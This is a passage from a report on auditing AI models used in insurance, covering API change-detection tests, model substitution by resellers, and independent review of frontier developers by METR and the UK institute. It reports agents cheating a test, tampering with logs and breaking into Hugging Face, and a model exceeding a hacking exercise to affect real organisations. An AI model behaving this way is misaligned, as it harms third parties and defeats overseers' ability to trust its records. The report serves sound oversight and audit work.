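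The customer can check for a change with a two-sample test, which compares repeated answers from two periods. Suppose the software vendor asks the model 100 times in March whether a certain claim file shows that a leak began before the policy did, and gets 60 yeses. It asks another 100 times in June and gets 42.

1. Calculate the gap between the two periods, which is 18 percentage points.
2. Mix the 200 answers together, deal them at random into two groups of 100, and calculate the gap again.
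3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Count how often chance alone produces a gap of 18 points or more. Here it would do so in about 1.6% of the shuffles.

The vendor has fairly good evidence that something changed. But if it runs the test every day, it needs a stricter standard, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

Longer answers need a measure of how similar two texts are. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

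MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the earlier period, y and y′ are two from the later one, and E means the average over many pairs. The function k counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If two answers from the same period match at 20 positions on average, and answers from different periods match at only 14, the result is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. If the model has not changed, the result should be close to zero. The customer shuffles the answers as before to see how large a result could arise by chance.

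Cai and colleagues found that a model's text is often not enough to identify it. The test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. A program trained to recognise models by their writing style did no better than guessing when it had to tell a model from its compressed version. Asking a model for its name was also unreliable, since a hidden instruction could make it give a different name. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, which for the claims tool would mean realistic claim files.

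Some services also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They compared each token's average log probability in two adjacent 24-hour periods, then averaged the differences over all tokens. Because the figures fluctuate even when a model stays the same, they counted only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose parameters are public. They found none in the 19 models that OpenAI hosted itself, but one in GPT-4o as hosted on Microsoft's Azure. A customer may therefore need to monitor the host as well as the developer.

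Hourly monitoring by this method would cost about 14 cents a year for a model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for a much less sensitive text-based test. But only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned log probabilities. Anthropic did not offer them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. The researchers also could not confirm most of the 37 changes. Of the four companies they asked, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

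A newer method doesn't need log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. Even a tiny change to the model can make one of those words stop appearing. They found such prompts for 78% of 131 hosted models. In a separate 23-day trial on 53 models, they detected eight lasting changes. The host's public log confirmed one of these, in which the host had redirected customers from one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

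This method works best at the lowest temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Anthropic's newer Claude models do not accept that setting, and in October 2026 Anthropic removed it from the latest version of its interface. The method also failed on two models whose host hid their reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first word. The researchers tested only fairly cheap services, so their results are weaker evidence about the most expensive frontier models.

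Partial swaps are even harder to detect. If a host sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, about 180 of 200 test answers will still come from the advertised one. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that counts individual answers the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write, after allowing for legitimate differences in settings. The test had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% swap with 200 requests in 13 of the 16 settings tested. Two older tests, held to the same false-alarm standard, detected no swaps in the main comparisons. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees.

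The test did poorly when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary settings. It never detected a 10% swap and detected a 25% swap only 7% of the time. It also requires the advertised model's parameters, so it cannot check Claude, GPT or Gemini.

Resellers are a much greater risk than the developers' own services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three unofficial services that claimed to provide models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and 45.83% of its identity checks failed. An insurer can reduce this risk with little effort by requiring its vendor to buy only from the developer or an authorised host and to show the account records.

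### Why claims summaries are harder to test than scores

Even if the model never changed, the insurer would still have to find out whether the summaries are good. Their wording varies, as with the medical summaries that RGA tested, so the insurer cannot match each one to a stored answer. It could instead have an experienced handler list the facts in each file that affect payment, then check whether the summary includes them.

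Testing the model requires several summaries of each file, because it may include a fact one time and omit it the next. If it leaves out a contractor's warning 20% of the time, a test with one summary will miss the problem 80% of the time. A test with ten summaries will miss it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

The tool's behaviour also depends on parts that the developer does not control. If the software vendor tells the model to keep summaries under 200 words, the summaries may start to omit the second estimate, even though the model is the same. A model that can look up the policy wording may give a wrong summary because the search returned last year's policy. Neither problem would appear in a developer's notice, and a two-sample test that sends questions straight to the model would miss both. Running a frozen test set of claim files through the finished product could catch them.

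The largest difference from the roof score is that no later event shows whether a summary was right. An insurer can check a roof score against later claims for leaks. But if a summary omits a letter and the homeowner accepts a low payment, the file looks like any other closed claim. Complaints reveal some errors, but as the appeals against UnitedHealth showed, they cannot establish the error rate among people who never complain.

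The insurer can run its own comparison on 400 randomly chosen claims. For each claim, one handler could set a payment from the summary and another from the complete file, without seeing each other's figure. Suppose the two payments differ substantially on 24 claims, or 6%. Handlers also disagree when both read the complete file, so the insurer needs a second group of 400 claims to measure how often that happens. If the rate there is 4%, the two-point difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the insurer would need nearly 1,900 claims in each group. Reviewing that many claims is expensive for a tool that costs $100,000 a year, and a small insurer would probably have to share the work with the vendor's other customers.

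AI agents that act on a claim are harder to test because the insurer has to judge a series of actions as well as the text. OpenAI's terms make the customer responsible for supervising its agents and for what they do. According to ConductAtlas, in October 2026 Google extended its restrictions on high-risk use to agents.

### Many insurers, few developers

An insurer can depend on one developer without knowing it. The hypothetical insurer might buy a claims summary tool from one vendor, a fraud tool from another and a customer chatbot from a third, and all three might run on the same model. If the developer suspends the service, the insurer loses all three. Anthropic can end a customer's contract without cause on 30 days' notice, and it accepts no liability for losses when it suspends access under its terms.

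Shared errors may be more harmful than an outage, because they are harder to notice. Suppose the fraud tool wrongly flags 2% of honest claims, and 5% of summaries omit evidence in the customer's favour. If the errors are unrelated, about 10 of every 10,000 honest claims will have both. If both tools misread the same kind of handwritten receipt, as many as 200 could have both. The handler would then see a fraud warning and a summary that seems to support it, and might treat them as independent evidence.

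Financial regulators have been concerned about such dependence for several years. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities in major economies, warned that reliance on a few AI suppliers could make the financial system more vulnerable. In October 2025, it found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring this reliance. They had no agreed way to judge which AI services were critical. They also lacked data, which an insurer cannot supply if it knows only the name of its software vendor.

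The EU has gone further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. These companies must keep a register of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors, and their contracts for critical functions must include rights to inspect and audit the supplier. European supervisors can also oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Supervisors can therefore question the company that hosts a Claude or GPT model about outages and security, but this direct oversight does not cover the company that trained it. The rules also focus on whether a service is secure and keeps working, so a model that meets both conditions but writes misleading summaries could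 satisfy them.

Haridas (2026), in *Model Independence Is the AI Strategy Insurers Can't Afford to Ignore*, advises insurers to build systems that can switch between models. He argues that developers often retire models with little notice, and that a company that has built one into its claims work must then redo its connections, tests and procedures. Keeping the same model but switching hosts is easier, since Claude is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. But that protects the insurer only if the host fails, because a fault in the model would be present on every host.

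A second model protects the insurer only if the insurer has already tested it, which roughly doubles the cost of testing. For the claims summary, a cheaper backup is to have handlers read the complete file for a few weeks. The insurer should ask each vendor for the name and version of the underlying model to find out which of its tools share a developer. It could then make sure that tools that check each other's work don't depend on the same model.

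## Independent review of frontier developers compared with insurance model review

Neither the hypothetical insurer nor its software vendor can inspect the frontier model that summarises the insurer's claim files. A trusted reviewer could inspect it on behalf of every customer, as Florida's commission does for hurricane models. Frontier developers already give some outside reviewers access, and since October 2026 one team has worked inside Anthropic with much the same access as an employee.

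These reviewers mostly study dangers that have little to do with insurance. They test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it could act against its developer's wishes. The insurer would therefore learn little about its claims summaries from a favourable review. But the reviewers, like an insurance department, must deal with a supplier that shows its secrets only to people it trusts.

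### Who reviews developers now

| Reviewer | Basis for its work | Typical access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, a US non-profit | Agreement with each developer | Ranges from a written report to a desk inside the company | METR, but the developer can require redactions |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Voluntary cooperation | Models before or after release, sometimes with safeguards off | The institute publishes its own reports |
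| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements, the first signed in 2024 | Models before and after release | The centre, within the terms of its agreements |
| Accenture, SecureBio and other contractors | Contract with the developer | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the contract |

None of these reviewers has a legal right to enter a US developer's offices, so the developer decides how much each one sees. For METR's 2025 tests of GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", much as a vendor answers an insurer's questionnaire. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February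 to March 2026)* (2026).

A reviewer can sometimes test a model in a state that ordinary customers never see. The UK institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own account in August, more than two months before Anthropic's. It no longer enables internet access by default, because testing a frontier model can itself do harm, a risk that doesn't arise with a model that scores roofs.

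The closest access so far began on 15 October. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get "employee-like access". It gave them company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can still make them remove certain sensitive details.

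### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its models between February and July. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

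Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the rating from eight claims. The most important are that:

- the models probably lack strong abilities to do harm unnoticed;
- the misalignment Anthropic knows about would cause little harm;
- severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that runs through all of a model's behaviour, is very unlikely;
- monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment.

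In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument under an older agreement, without the access announced in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Their position resembled that of NAIC staff, who read an insurer's filing without running the model.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

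The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. METR could warn the public, but readers could not examine the examples themselves.

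An example with invented figures shows how METR could accept the conclusion and reject much of the argument. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance that such a model would try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If the monitoring is weaker than thought and the safeguards would fail 80% of the time, the risk rises only to 0.16%. But if the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, these weaker safeguards leave a risk of 8%, so evidence that was good enough for July's models could be badly inadequate for their successors.

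METR had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier report about the risk of a model automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic had not shown this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version, so a reviewer can still improve a report without the power to reject it.

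Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

### More access for METR, less evidence for the public

Two more METR reviews, based on extensive internal data, followed on 5 November. They examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research, which could make later models dangerous sooner than expected. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

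This time Anthropic used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

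That table gives the public more information than the NAIC's review team does, but less than Florida publishes about hurricane models. Readers of the November assessment have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's work at OpenAI was closer to an insurance examination, because it began after something had gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days on the company's premises. Two of them worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

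They found that about 1,200 agents had shared an unsanctioned message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents worked together for days on ways to cheat the test and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents joined the attack, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

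The board held more than 70,000 messages. To read every message once, each of the three investigators would have had to read almost 500 an hour, even if all three had worked eight hours on each of the six days. A visit that short has to rely on searches, samples and AI tools. The records were also unreliable, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed. An insurance examiner who samples an AI agent's claim decisions may likewise need to compare the agent's log with bank payments and emails that the agent could not alter.

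OpenAI could redact the findings too. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the places they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

About a month after METR published its findings, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

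Their accounts differ from OpenAI's. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak said the company told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press and said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict its access.

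Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

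The dispute could weaken outside review even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A reviewer who spends six days in a company needs employees to explain which logs exist and what they mean, and employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less. This would affect a state examiner less, because the law entitles the department to an insurer's records.

### Five points of comparison

Florida's commission came closest to meeting the four conditions described earlier for a trusted reviewer. The table adds a fifth, whether the reviewer's income depends on the company it reviews.

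| Condition | Insurance review at its best | Frontier AI | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to bar use | Florida insurers cannot base hurricane rates on an unaccepted model | EU authorities can restrict or withdraw a model, but the US and UK reviewers cannot | Only in the EU |
| Agreed standards | The commission publishes them before vendors submit | Each developer largely sets its own thresholds | No |
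| Stable versions | A vendor's accepted model stays fixed until a later cycle | Named versions can stay fixed, but new ones arrive within months | Partly |
| Measurable outcomes | Each hurricane produces many claims | Developers can count incidents, but there is no record of catastrophes | Partly |
| Independent payment | The state's hurricane fund pays the staff | Taxpayers fund the government bodies, and METR worked at OpenAI unpaid | Mostly |

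Frontier AI review comes closest to insurance model review on payment, but a reviewer can lack independence in other ways. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but one of them, Accenture, has a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude. An insurance regulator would probably want a reviewer without that interest.

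METR's lack of power is more serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR can publish an embarrassing report, which may be enough while Anthropic wants to be seen as careful. But METR could not have stopped the company from using a model in July, even if it had found a high risk.

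The European Commission does have such a power. As well as fining developers under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, demand changes and, if necessary, restrict the model or take it off the market. It does not appear to have done so yet.

Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "auditing" because developers do not make standardised claims that an auditor could check. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it. Florida's commission would have a similar problem if each vendor chose the storms used to test its model and set its own pass mark. Anthropic revised two of its risk thresholds in the same August report in which it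 assessed its models against them.

Models can also change before a review is finished. Jurkovic and colleagues published their assessment 97 days after 15 July, the date of the models they assessed. California took longer to review Verisk's wildfire model, but its determination lasts four years, whereas Anthropic may replace a frontier model within about a year.

Reviewers can measure outcomes only for lesser harms. The UK institute's nine incidents in 43 runs give a rate of 21%, but allowing for chance, the true rate in that exercise could be from about 11% to 35%. This rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the exercise asked the model to hack. Counts from other records can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into real systems. It found a fourth only because it was gathering transcripts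 for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude check the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious.

Reviewers are much better placed to answer insurers' own questions, such as how often a claims tool omits an important fact. They could measure this without seeing the model's parameters, but no frontier reviewer appears to offer it as a regular service.

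### Audit levels and new laws

In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier developers, proposed four "AI assurance levels" that would make it easier to tell a brief review from a thorough one. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. Higher levels require more access and more checking of the company's statements. At the highest, auditors verify continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The institute recommended the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

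Labels like these would stop a developer from presenting every outside review as equally strong. The METR review of 20 October, based on one document, would rank below the November work inside the company. But a higher level would mean a more thorough review, not a safer model, and buyers could confuse the two, as they do with SOC 2 reports.

Recent laws require more disclosure but little independent review. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest frontier developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These developers must also describe how they use outside evaluators and, for each new frontier model, how much those evaluators helped assess its catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers,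 and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It sets up an office for frontier developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which also told insurers how to test their models for bias. The department could in time question an insurer about a claims tool and the developer about the model behind it. Neither state's law requires an independent audit or makes developers wait for approval before releasing a model.

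The EU's code of practice is stricter. Its signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find no suitable evaluator. The second exception resembles the Model Bulletin's "where appropriate and available", and it could matter a great deal while so few organisations can do the testing.

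State duties may not last. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a draft federal bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state AI law. He considers the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others.

### What developers object to

Developers' main objection is that reviewers could leak what they see. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious users or competitors. Attackers also target reviewers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through a part of its systems it had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its security spending.

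If reviewers work on the developer's computers, this risk is lower because the secrets can stay with the developer. But the reviewers then depend more on the developer, which can watch what they open and withdraw their access. State insurance departments face the same tradeoff when they review a vendor's model at its offices instead of taking copies.

Developers also want room to change their safety rules as the technology changes. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei defended Anthropic's decision to drop its earlier unilateral commitments to slow or stop development, arguing that the flexibility was necessary. The argument has some merit because tests of catastrophic risk go out of date quickly. But Florida's commission also revises its standards regularly, and vendors do not decide the revisions. Cotra suggests a different remedy for immature standards, publishing the evidence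 so that other researchers can dispute it, which conflicts directly with Anthropic's redactions.

### Tests in secure hardware

Some of the secrecy problem may have a technical solution. Certain processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A developer could then let an evaluator test a model without revealing its weights (the parameters), and the evaluator could keep the test questions secret from the developer. A test would work like this:

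1. The two sides agree on the program that will run the test, and both inspect its code.
2. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the program in the enclave and signs it with a key built into the chip.
3. Each side checks the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.
4. The program puts the questions to the model inside the enclave and releases only the result they agreed on, such as an error rate.

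OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. The pilot showed that the steps work, but it used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and harmless biology questions, so it did not show that they work for a frontier model.

The extra computing seems cheap. Phala, which sells this kind of computing, reported in 2024 that typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed by less than 10%. A test that normally costs $5,000 in computing time would then cost less than $5,600. Preparing the program and having both sides check it would probably cost far more.

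The enclave is only as secure as the chip it runs on. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from several makers' enclaves with equipment costing under $1,000, although they needed physical access to the server. A developer that owns the server has that access, so the evaluator's questions are more exposed than the developer's model. The signature proves only which program and weights ran in the test, so the evaluator would need a similar signature from the service customers use to know that they get the same model.

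An enclave also cannot replace the people inside the company. METR lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples of how it worked, and testing the model alone would not have produced those examples.

The method could be more useful to an insurer than to a study of catastrophic risk. The hypothetical insurer could run its frozen set of claim files through the vendor's complete tool in an enclave and receive only the error rates. The vendor would never see the files, so it could not train on them, and customers' letters and repair estimates would stay private. The insurer would still need the vendor and the developer to agree to the test.
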